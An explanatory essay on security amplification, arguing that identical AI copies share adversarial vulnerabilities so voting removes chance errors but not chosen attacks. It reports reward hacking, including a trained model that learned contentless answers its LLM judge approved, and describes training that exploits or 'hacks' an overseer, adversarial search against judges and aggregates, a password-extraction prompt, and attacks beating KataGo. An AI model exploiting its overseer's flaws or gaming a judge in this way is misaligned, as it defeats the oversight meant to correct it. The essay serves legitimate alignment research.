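# Why identical copies share adversarial vulnerabilities: the independence objection to security amplification

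## What security amplification asks of a group of copies

Security amplification is the problem of combining many copies of an agent into a system that is much harder to attack than the agent alone. Paul Christiano posed it in October 2016 as a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The agent can be a person, a model of a person, or an AI model. A copy is another run of the same agent, identical except for its input and any random sampling. The aggregate is the whole system, including the rule that combines the copies' answers. An attack is an input that makes an agent or an aggregate behave badly with high probability, such as a slick argument that convinces whoever reads it of something false.

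Copies share their weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one copy misleads the others too. An attacker who knows how the aggregate works can also search directly for inputs that mislead it. This is the independence objection. Christiano made the point about plain copying himself, so the dispute is over the ways around it. The interest in a secure group of copies comes from a training scheme called iterated amplification.

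### One round of iterated amplification

Developers who train an AI system need a way to tell it how well it is doing. A program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the correct labels for photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as designing a city's transit system, which no single person can do well or even judge well. Its proposal relies on the fact that a person with helpers can do more than a person alone.

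*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example. A person asks an agent whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the agent answers, "I don't know." The person then asks copies of the agent simpler questions. They answer that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble, which answers the question the agent could not answer alone.

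This aggregate is slow. Christiano imagines an agent that runs in one second and an aggregate that may take a whole day. Distillation recovers the speed. The developers collect many questions with the aggregate's answers and train a single fast agent to give those answers directly. The new agent can compare salt and sugar in one step. It replaces the old agent as the helper, the person uses the subquestions for something harder, and the process repeats.

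Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in the person's role. In one problem, the model sees a shuffle of up to 64 items and must predict where an item lands after many repeats of that shuffle. The algorithm halves the problem by splitting 2k repeats into k repeats followed by another k. The model answers at random at the start, but the algorithm can solve two or three repeats without its help, so the model learns those first. With that model's help, the aggregate can handle four to seven repeats, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the hand-coded algorithm per task, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples.

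These results are evidence that the loop can build up ability, but they have no bearing on security, because the questions were sampled at random, no attacker took part, and a hand-coded algorithm has no human weaknesses to pass on. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages and set out what the person must be able to do. To defend a computer network, the person must be able to split the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways those might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The basic picture has not changed much since. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a template in which a human supervisor divides a complex task among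 weaker AIs, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a way to build a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones.

### How the starting agent's weaknesses get passed on

Iterated amplification uses no outside measure of a good answer. The final agent learns what counts as good only from how the person split the questions and combined the replies. This makes the scheme attractive, because people's goals are too complicated to write down, but it also means that the agent inherits the flaws in the person's judgement.

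Christiano thought there were many such vulnerabilities, because complicated systems typically turn out to have many in computer security. People fall for tricks and give in to threats, and the software they use to enter their judgements has bugs. Stranger inputs may also derange a reader for reasons nobody would guess in advance.

An agent can acquire vulnerabilities by imitating a person. If a certain letter would persuade the person to do something foolish, it would also persuade an accurate imitator to do the same. Making the imitation more accurate doesn't help, because the foolish response is part of what the imitator is trying to match.

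Training on approval is worse. Here the agent tries many outputs and learns to produce whatever the overseer (the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal) rates highly. Some outputs will earn high ratings for bad reasons, and hard optimisation tends to find them. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay, the research group FAR AI rates how likely the system in training is to exploit the system that supervises it. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned model of human approval "high", plain imitation "low-medium", and the imitative form of iterated amplification "medium". FAR AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but the argument about approval seems right, because when the overseer's rating is the objective, fooling the overseer is one way to score well.

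More rounds of amplification do not remove the weaknesses. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers questions with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, this process would produce an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger sees this as an advantage, since people can control what the humans in the tree do and can hope to ensure that nothing else in it is optimising. The tree is less reassuring for security, because if the same person sits at every point, every point has the same blind spots.

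### Failing by chance and failing on a chosen input

An agent that nearly always behaves well can still go wrong by bad luck. Christiano models this as randomly drawing a policy, which is a rule that turns inputs into actions. With probability 1 − ε the policy behaves well on every input, and with probability ε it is one that an adversary picked. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining several draws into an aggregate whose chance of being bad, δ, is much smaller than ε.

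Without a step like this, iterated amplification would undermine itself, because naively combining agents makes the result less reliable. Suppose an aggregate relies on ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of going bad, and a single bad copy spoils the result. The aggregate then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, and after a few more rounds failure is almost certain. The toy experiments showed a mild version of this problem. The aggregate was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than the model was on questions at the level below, because the aggregate needed several correct subanswers at once.

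In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that he might feel an urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. Reliability amplification would combine several people like him into a group that wants this only one day in a billion. He thought this was probably possible, because two members of a sufficiently trustworthy group are very unlikely to feel the urge on the same day, and the others can outvote the one who does.

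Now suppose the cause is an argument that would convince a copy of Paul to sabotage the group's work. Showing the same argument to ten copies would convince all ten, so the failure now depends on the input rather than the day. Let p(x) be the chance that one copy behaves badly on input x. Reliability amplification reduces the chance of failure on inputs where p(x) is already small, but it does nothing for inputs where p(x) is close to one. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents so that such inputs become much harder to find.

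Christiano does not count it as a solution if the aggregate finds its own weak spots and patches them one at a time, though a clever enough aggregate might be able to do this. The starting agent may be too weak to find its flaws in any reasonable time, and the attacker may be smarter than the defender. So the method has to repair vulnerabilities that nobody has identified.

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input. He considered using the share of all inputs that are bad, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Suppose an agent fails on any message containing one particular eight-word sentence. Practically no random message contains it, whether the sentence is a famous slogan or eight words picked blindly from a dictionary. Yet an attacker might guess the slogan in an afternoon, while an outsider could try for centuries to find the random words. If finding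 a bad input takes an exponential amount of work, then in practice nobody will run into one, even though some exist.

A drawback of this measure is that difficulty depends on who is searching. Whoever planted the eight words does not have to search at all, and an attacker with the model's weights and source code can search more easily than one who can only send it queries. Christiano grants that difficulty is not a single number, and asks only that some notion of it increase significantly.

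### Why each round has to multiply the attacker's cost

How much each round of security amplification increases the work needed to find an attack matters a great deal. If finding one attack on the starting agent takes one unit of work, then after 20 rounds it takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, units if each round doubles the work, but only 21 if each round adds one unit.

Against an attacker with a budget of 1,000 units, a defender who doubles the difficulty each round puts the aggregate out of reach after ten rounds, while one who adds a single unit each round needs a thousand. If the attacker's budget then doubles, the first defender needs one more round and the second needs another thousand. Christiano required each step to multiply the difficulty because attackers' budgets grow, and the attacker he had most in mind was an AI system's own optimisation.

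Distillation makes 20 rounds practical for the defender because each round ends with one fast agent, so the next aggregate of ten copies needs only ten runs of that agent. Without distillation, each round would multiply the number of runs by ten, and a single answer after 20 rounds would take 10²⁰ runs of the original agent. With distillation, the attacker's work can grow exponentially over the rounds while the defender's computation per answer stays constant.

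This works only if each round multiplies the attacker's work by a factor greater than one. The doubling is only an illustration. Plain copying gives a factor of one, because an argument that fools one copy fools all ten, so the attack is no harder after 20 rounds than it was at the start. Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which no copy reads the whole input, as a procedure that might do better. He expected that even if it worked, it would be hard to tell whether it was improving security.

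### What Christiano left out, and what he hoped to gain

Christiano said explicitly that the starting agent must already be reasonably secure. If random inputs break it with significant probability, amplification cannot help, just as voting cannot help a group whose members are usually wrong. He believed that people meet this requirement because one can set up a human judge whom other humans cannot reliably exploit. That seems plausible, but it only covers human attackers, and the later rounds would have to withstand stronger ones.

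A second limit concerns the learning process. Security amplification, if it works, removes the vulnerabilities that came from the human. But distillation trains a new model every round, and that model can have flaws that no human ever had, or be unable to represent a secure policy. Christiano set these problems aside for separate treatment, but they are significant. The FAR AI essay describes an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97 percent of games, though it was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo learned largely by playing itself. A look-ahead search improved on the network's moves, and the network then learned from the search. This process closely resembles iterated amplification, and it did not remove the weakness.

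Security amplification also cannot protect an overseer from the agent that the overseer is training. Distillation already requires the overseer to understand what that agent is doing, a separate problem that Christiano calls informed oversight, so security amplification has to assume that problem is solved.

Besides safer systems generally, Christiano hoped to get a judge that people could trust with the results of a very large search. The agents would not necessarily become cleverer over the rounds; they would only lose their human quirks. A weak but well-behaved agent could then score the plans that a powerful search finds, which Christiano considered one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of such a search without giving up alignment. An ordinary judge cannot do this. Suppose it mistakenly gives a very high score to one plan in a million. It will almost never see such a plan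 among a hundred, but it will see about a thousand of them among a billion, and if it scores those above the good plans, the search will select one of them.

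## Why voting removes chance errors but not chosen ones

The simplest aggregate puts the same question to several copies and takes the majority answer. As before, p(x) is the chance that one copy behaves badly on input x. The copies run the same program on the same input, so only random sampling can make their answers differ. A language model picks each word by a weighted random draw, and each copy draws separately. For a given x, the copies therefore fail independently, each with probability p(x).

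A vote of three goes wrong if at least two copies fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, which adds up to 3p² − 2p³. For 101 copies, the sum covers every outcome with 51 or more failures.

| One copy, p(x) | Majority of 3 copies | Majority of 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | about 10⁻⁷³ |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.000013 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

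Voting reduces errors on an input x only if p(x) is below one half. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If p(x) is above one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, which helps the attacker. An input that misleads a single copy 60% of the time misleads a majority of 101 copies 98% of the time.

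Voting gives some protection against an attacker who relies on luck. Suppose the best input anyone has found works 1 percent of the time, and the attacker sends it a hundred times. The chance of at least one success is 63 percent against a single copy and about 3 percent against a vote of three copies. But the attacks that matter for security amplification work with high probability, and voting doesn't protect against those. Voting also doesn't help if the developers switch off random sampling, because every p(x) is then either zero or one and all the copies give the same answer.

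### Two agents with the same error rate

Tests of AI systems usually report an average error rate over many inputs, but the average alone is not enough to tell whether voting will help. For example, one agent might have a 1 percent chance of failing on every input, while another always fails on 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest. Both have an average error rate of 1 percent. A vote among three copies cuts the first agent's rate to 0.03 percent, but the second agent's rate stays at 1 percent however many copies vote.

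Running each agent twice on the same random inputs tells them apart. On a given x, two copies both fail with probability p(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is the mean of p², which by the definition of variance equals

mean(p)² + Var(p).

Var(p) is the amount by which the rate of joint failures exceeds what independent errors would produce. For the evenly unreliable agent it is zero, so two copies fail together on one input in ten thousand. For the agent with the blind spot it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Adding the 0.0001 expected from independent errors gives a joint failure rate of 0.01, the same as the failure rate of a single copy, so whenever one copy fails the other fails too.

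Dividing Var(p) by mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)) gives the correlation ρ between two copies' failures, which is zero for the evenly unreliable agent and one for the agent with the blind spot. A standard formula from survey statistics converts N correlated voters into an equivalent N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses it to explain why repeated attempts help less than expected. The same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten.

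These equivalents describe how tightly the vote share clusters, but they are a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* also proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared conditions push the voters' accuracy below one half. For copies of one agent, the shared condition is the input, so the limit is the share of inputs on which p(x) exceeds one half. Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of the time on 2.5 percent of inputs and never elsewhere. Its average error is again 1 percent, and the correlation is about 0.39, so by the formula no number of copies is equivalent to more than about two and a half independent votes. Yet a large enough vote removes practically all of its errors, because its failure rate is below one half on every input.

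All of this assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who has found one input in the blind spot can send it every time, which raises the error rate from 1 percent to 100 percent. Security therefore depends on the largest p(x) among the inputs the attacker can find. The vote's failure probability rises with p(x), so the input that is worst for one copy is also worst for a vote of any size. The attacker can therefore search on a single copy and use the result unchanged against the group.

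### Jurors who all see the same evidence

Theorists of voting found this problem in human juries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, common causes are enough to correlate jurors' votes, even if the jurors vote in secret and never talk. They hear the same witnesses, share a language and ways of reasoning, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the case wrong, that is some evidence that the testimony was misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too.

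One way to make the votes independent is to hold their common causes fixed. Condorcet's theorem then requires each juror to be right more often than not under every possible set of circumstances, including a trial full of liars who seem honest. Holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible but makes this competence requirement less plausible. The same tradeoff applies to copies of an agent. Fixing x makes their failures independent, but the vote is then safe only if p(x) is below one half for every x.

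*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes a jury in this position. In Condorcet's model, each vote is a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty. In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Suppose an observer knows the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. In Condorcet's model, those votes don't help predict the eleventh. In the model with shared evidence, the observer should conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect another vote to acquit.

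They proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Voting removes jurors' individual errors in reading the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence that they all share. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and nothing else in the evidence clears that person, adding jurors doesn't help. If the evidence is misleading in 10 percent of cases, even an enormous jury gets about 10 percent of its verdicts wrong.

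Copies under attack are worse off than these jurors. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret any given body of evidence as an ideal observer would, so their juries fail only when the ideal observer would also fail. But the agent may reliably misread an attack that an ideal observer would recognize immediately.

The encyclopedia describes a weaker assumption, called a tendency to competence, under which bigger groups can still be expected to do better. It requires only that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. This seems reasonable for ordinary cases, but it depends on how often hard cases come up, which an attacker decides.

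### Christiano's three agents

An AI system's answer can vary with the agent that training happened to produce, the sampling noise in that agent's answers, and the input. A vote among separately trained agents averages out chance differences from training. A vote among copies of one agent averages out sampling noise. Neither vote averages over inputs, because all the voters receive the same one.

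The reliability amplification scheme that Christiano proposed in October 2016 addresses the chance of drawing a bad agent. It draws three agents, each bad with probability ε as before, and has them talk for a while. Each agent then proposes an action, all three vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three agents are good, the chosen action is good. If two or more are bad, the scheme fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε², or 0.0003 when ε is 0.01. The hard case is one bad agent among three, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be ε again, no better than a single agent. So the scheme depends on good agents recognising one another, or one another's good proposals, at least slightly better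 than chance. Christiano thought any real advantage would be enough, since repeating the procedure can enlarge it.

Voting on what to do is harder than the usual engineering practice of computing something three times and taking the majority, because many answers can be acceptable. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents that pick different good answers have no way to agree, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the error rate can never fall below 1 percent.

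Long tasks add a further problem because three good agents may propose different first steps, each belonging to a different plan. Choosing one step commits the group to one agent's plan, and if that agent later goes bad, the other two cannot continue the plan. Christiano answers that the agents must work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If the bad draw is a malicious superintelligence and the two good draws are ordinary people, the people may well lose the argument.

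A commenter on the post objected that the mechanism relies on independent results, and that combining three identical agents isn't useful. Christiano agreed. He noted that his definition requires a good agent to be good on all inputs, and referred the commenter to security amplification for agents that fail on a small fraction of inputs.

The commenter's point applies even without an attacker. If a developer trains one network and uses three copies of it as voters, then a bad network makes all three voters bad. With ε at 0.01, voting among three independently drawn networks lowers the failure rate to about 0.0003, while voting among three copies of one network leaves it at 0.01. Training three networks separately would restore the benefit of voting in Christiano's model, though real networks trained separately can still fail on the same inputs.

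Another commenter noticed that the scheme makes things worse on any question where the agents are likely to fail, and recognised this as the problem of security amplification. The commenter was still puzzled by the remaining failures. Why would a failure of motivation be all or nothing, regardless of the input, when some inputs would surely almost always trigger it? The commenter suggested that the agents might start with inputs too small to corrupt them, but then saw that such agents would never fail, so there would be no failure probability left to reduce.

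Christiano's definition resolves most of the puzzle because the chance lies in which agent is drawn. Training involves randomness, for example in a network's starting weights, so two runs on the same data could produce one good agent and one bad one. Still, the commenter was right to find the model artificial. A real agent can be an unlucky draw and also have inputs that reliably make it fail. The model leaves out the second kind of failure so that the first can be studied alone, so a proof that three agents suffice in the model is no evidence that they would withstand an attack.

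Christiano wrote that if ten copies of him all read the argument for sabotaging the group's work, "we'll just have ten copies all of whom are behaving incorrigibly", meaning that all ten would have stopped cooperating honestly with the user. This conclusion depends on the argument working nearly every time. If it worked on only 30 percent of readings, it would persuade a majority of ten copies about 5 percent of the time, and the group would be a real improvement on a single copy.

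### How far voting goes when nobody is attacking

Voting among copies can be very effective on the right task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to the same small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, giving it the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

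If one call fails with probability p, and all the failures give the same wrong answer, then the wrong answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the model achieved on its shorter responses, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing a wrong answer to one in a billion. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about one in a thousand, whereas a single call per move would produce about a thousand mistakes. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. But the formula has the same threshold as a majority vote. If the error rate p is above one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

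The calculation treats every move as equally hard. To check how far this was true, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at such a low error rate each run would contain at most a few dozen errors, and the sample could easily miss a rare blind spot.

In the full run, if the error rate had been uniform, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they included long, rambling responses and repaired badly formatted ones. By the variance formula, the excess directly measures how unevenly the errors fall across moves. Discarding overlong and misformatted responses removed some of the excess, because those responses tended to come from calls in which the reasoning had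 become confused.

Move 10,241 was the worst and took 18 votes to settle. The position lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model read one peg's list backwards, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and put disk 13 on that peg, although disk 2 was on top. Two competing wrong answers contained this same illegal move and counted as different only because they wrote down the resulting position differently, which split the votes for the error. The correct answer still won, and its lead grew with further sampling, so p for this move was apparently low enough for voting to work.

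The difficult position turned up among a million that the puzzle generated, without anyone looking for it. Someone who could choose the positions would start from this one and try to make it even harder. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail, and they call such errors an open problem.

Voting over repeated calls helps much less when a model's mistakes are mostly consistent. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents. On 30 test items, taking the majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting corrected some wrong answers and overruled some right ones in the minority, as one would expect if the chance of a correct answer is above one half on some items and below it on others.

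People show a milder version of this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a 2008 finding by Vul and Pashler that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people. It also cites a 2025 result in which taking the median of 30 reasoning paths from one model helped weak models a lot but didn't help the strongest.

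Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so copies may do better as checkers. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one model generate a response and six identical checkers vote on it. If too few approved, the generator tried again. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, though its predicted failure rates follow from its own formula only with three.)

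In one test, the generator solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, 62 percent of its responses were wrong, compared with 15.6 percent of those that passed the checkers. In the other test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user whose prompt was designed to extract it. The bot leaked the password in 22 percent of responses without checkers and in 3.2 percent of responses that passed them.

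Watts and Sokol compared two ways of predicting these results. The simpler method assumes that the checkers are equally likely to approve any bad response. The other gives each sampled response its own approval rate, since some bad responses may be much more convincing than others. For the password test, the simpler method predicted a 2.2 percent failure rate and the other predicted 4.2 percent. The observed rate was between the two.

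The choice of method makes little practical difference with six checkers, but it matters a great deal when near certainty is needed. The simple method predicts that reducing password leaks to one in a trillion would take 41 times the resources of an unchecked response, while the detailed method predicts 160 times. As the vote gets stricter, convincing bad responses make up a growing share of the failures because the vote filters out the others.

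Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate keeps falling exponentially with cost as long as the response with the highest approval rate is safe. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible responses is astronomically large. If the most convincing response is a bad one, demanding more approvals eventually selects for it. The condition held for the responses they sampled, but they had picked the password prompt because it fooled the generator, and nobody had tried to write a prompt that would also produce a leak the checkers approve.

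## How an attacker optimises against the whole aggregate

A determined attacker would try to fool Watts and Sokol's generator and checkers at once. An aggregate takes an input and produces a behaviour, just as a single copy does, so the attacker can treat the group as one system, try inputs on it, keep the ones that come closest to working and vary those further. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows how the defence works and optimises against it. The second half of the independence objection is that even if copies failed on different inputs most of the time, an adaptive attacker could look for the inputs on which they fail together.

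### Attacking a vote through one copy

Against a plain majority vote, the attacker doesn't even need to search against the group. Suppose an odd number N of copies all read the same input x, and each behaves badly with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker has found an input for which p is above one half. The vote goes wrong if k copies fail, where k is more than half of N. It goes right if only N − k copies fail. Both outcomes can come about in the same number of ways, so the first is more likely than the second by a factor of

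(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ᴺ.

Since p is above one half, p/(1 − p) is greater than one, and since k is more than half of N, the exponent is at least one. The factor is therefore at least p/(1 − p) for every such pair of outcomes. Adding up the pairs shows that the vote's odds of failing are at least p/(1 − p), which are one copy's odds of failing, so the vote fails with probability at least p.

A plain vote doesn't make an attack harder if the attacker can run a copy in private. It does hinder an attacker who sees only the group's decisions, because it hides progress. Suppose a change to the input raises p, the chance that a single copy fails, from 0.30 to 0.35. With a private copy, the attacker can detect the improvement in about a thousand runs of each version. In a vote of 101 copies, the same change raises the group's failure rate from about one in 77,000 to about one in 1,000, so the attacker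 might send thousands of inputs without seeing a failure. The vote loses this protection if even one copy of the agent is leaked or made public.

By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of the voters keep the same verdict however an attacker varies the input within some range, the vote keeps that verdict too. This is useful for a committee of different models, where a robust majority can outvote a few weak members. Identical copies without random sampling are either all robust or all weak, so the theorem applies to them only when a single copy would already resist the attack.

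### Where the proof stops

The threshold of one half depends on sorting all answers into good and bad. Many systems instead choose the most common answer, which can win with much less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that the correct answer can still win such a vote when a model is right only 30 percent of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered.

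The same arithmetic can help an attacker. *SMSR* (2026) studies agents whose stored memory contains false entries planted by an attacker. The defence runs the agent several times and counts the answers as strings of text. Runs that repeat the planted claim tend to word it the same way, while "I don't know" answers from honest runs vary in wording, so the false claim can win even if only a minority of runs repeat it. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8 percent.

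The proof also assumes that every copy sees the whole of x. If each copy sees something different, an input that would mislead a reader of the whole may mislead only one copy, or none. The proof further assumes that the group only counts the copies' answers. If the copies instead criticise one another's reasons, or explore what would follow from each answer before the group chooses, the group's chance of failing is no longer a simple function of p(x).

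An attacker can still search for inputs that make such a group fail, since the group is still a single function from inputs to behaviour. Attacking the group could be harder than attacking one copy, or easier if one bad copy is enough to corrupt the result. The proof gives no bound either way, so the question is empirical.

### Training as the attacker

The attacker can be a training process. Training an agent on approval searches for outputs that the overseer rates highly, including ones it rates highly by mistake. If the overseer is an aggregate, the search runs against the whole aggregate and its combining rule. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, even if the search method is simple.

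In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to the people inside the scheme. He imagined a large group of humans with an IQ of 90, each working for a single day, and something much smarter trained to get high approval scores from them. He expected it to "hack" these humans, "who are not secure systems". In his example, the dangerous optimiser could also arise inside the group. With enough members following simple instructions, the group might carry out a search that none of them understands and that is aimed at winning their approval.

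Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that this would put the scheme "back to square one", even if every member had good intentions. He disputed only whether making the group more capable has to involve such a search, and said amplification works only if it can avoid one. He thought the dispute was about whether people can split difficult thinking into pieces that they still understand, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

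Yudkowsky liked the scheme's use of imitation, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, while an agent trained to maximise the person's approval may not be. But he doubted that this guarantee would hold if the imitation were inexact, especially against a smart adversary. Christiano didn't expect exact imitation to be possible and wasn't relying on it.

In a later online exchange, Christiano considered keeping the trained agent close to an imitation of the overseer. One version, called quantilizing, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the imitator would have produced. If the imitator would fool the overseer once in a million tries, an agent that picks from the top 1 percent of the imitator's outputs would do so at most a hundred times as often, or once in 10,000 tries, whereas unlimited optimisation puts no such bound on how often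 the agent fools the overseer.

Christiano thought that constraints like this were tricky but might help. He put most of his hope in security amplification, because he thought developers would have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. Generating many actions and taking the one with the highest score is a good way to make decisions, and an AI system that couldn't do this would fall behind those that could. Iterated amplification also strengthens any searching the humans do, so it would push towards exploiting those vulnerabilities even without training on approval.

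The other participant replied that a search run by the overseer should be safer than one run by the training algorithm. The overseer knows the situation, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw in the scoring. A training algorithm has only the safeguards that its designers chose in advance. The overseer's search may be safer to some degree, but the overseer can avoid those candidates only if it has some idea where its flaws are, and security amplification is supposed to work without that knowledge. The participant also worried that meta-execution would add flaws of its own, since people make mistakes when they split up tasks, just as programmers do when they write code.

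FAR AI's *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates both how able the system in training is to exploit the model that helps train it and how much incentive it has to do so. For training on a learned model of approval, the paper rates the ability "medium" and the incentive "high". It gives the same ratings to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and to related schemes for supervising systems that are hard to check. For the imitative form of iterated amplification, it rates the ability "high" and the incentive "low". An agent that asks copies of itself for help gains nothing by asking questions they will get wrong, but it is well placed to find such questions because it shares their weaknesses. If the agent does ask a harmful question, the bad answer can "infect" the rest of the tree of questions, a problem FAR AI connects to security amplification.

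### A judge that approved empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that exposed a judge's weakness by accident. The researchers were training a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, compared each response with a reference answer and was meant to reward those that matched. During the run, the responses suddenly shrank to a few words. On 5,000 further questions, 94 percent of the trained model's responses were the same stock phrase, with no attempt at a solution. The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses as correct, even though it had been given the reference answers.

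The researchers then gave ten contentless responses to a range of judges. They also tested a small aggregate by asking a judge to reason step by step, sampling its verdict five times and taking the majority. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, this lowered the average rate of false approvals across five sets of questions from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but the rate on grade-school maths problems rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent. For a smaller judge from the same family, the average rate rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

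The reasoning prompt probably caused most of these changes, since a vote of five mainly reproduces a single judge's most likely verdict. The experiment doesn't test the prompt and the vote separately. Still, a wrong majority in 95.5 percent of the maths cases means that p(x) was usually above one half with this prompt, and the proof shows that more votes can't help in that range.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty answers, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges almost never approved the ten test responses, none of which had appeared in the new training data. But results on ten fixed responses are weak evidence that a judge would withstand an attacker who searches for new ones.

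*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) runs a harder test by training a model against the hardened judge. With the original judge, one run of 500 training steps ended in blank responses that earned the full reward. With the hardened judge, the average number of wrongly approved answers over ten runs fell from 655 to 42. In the run that the researchers examined, the remaining errors were coherent but mistaken solutions, which is the kind of error one would expect from a judge. The result is encouraging, but 500 steps is a short search, and the improvement came from changing the agent, which plain copying can't do. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, considers this kind of flaw especially dangerous in training because the model can find it without help.

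### More search with the same Go network

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of capability amplification. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. Before each move, the search runs the network on thousands of possible future positions to suggest moves and estimate who is winning.

A Go program's search resembles an aggregate of copies, but neither assumption of the voting proof holds for it, because the network evaluates a different position in each run and the rule that combines the results does much more than count votes. Go is therefore a good place to test whether running one network many times can remove a weakness that every run shares.

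Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained the adversary described in FAR AI's essay by having it play against a frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect it. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before it loses the group, often until just one move before.

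That pattern suggests why extra search doesn't help much. The search relies on the network to evaluate positions, so unless it reaches the capture, looking at more positions mostly repeats the network's misjudgement.

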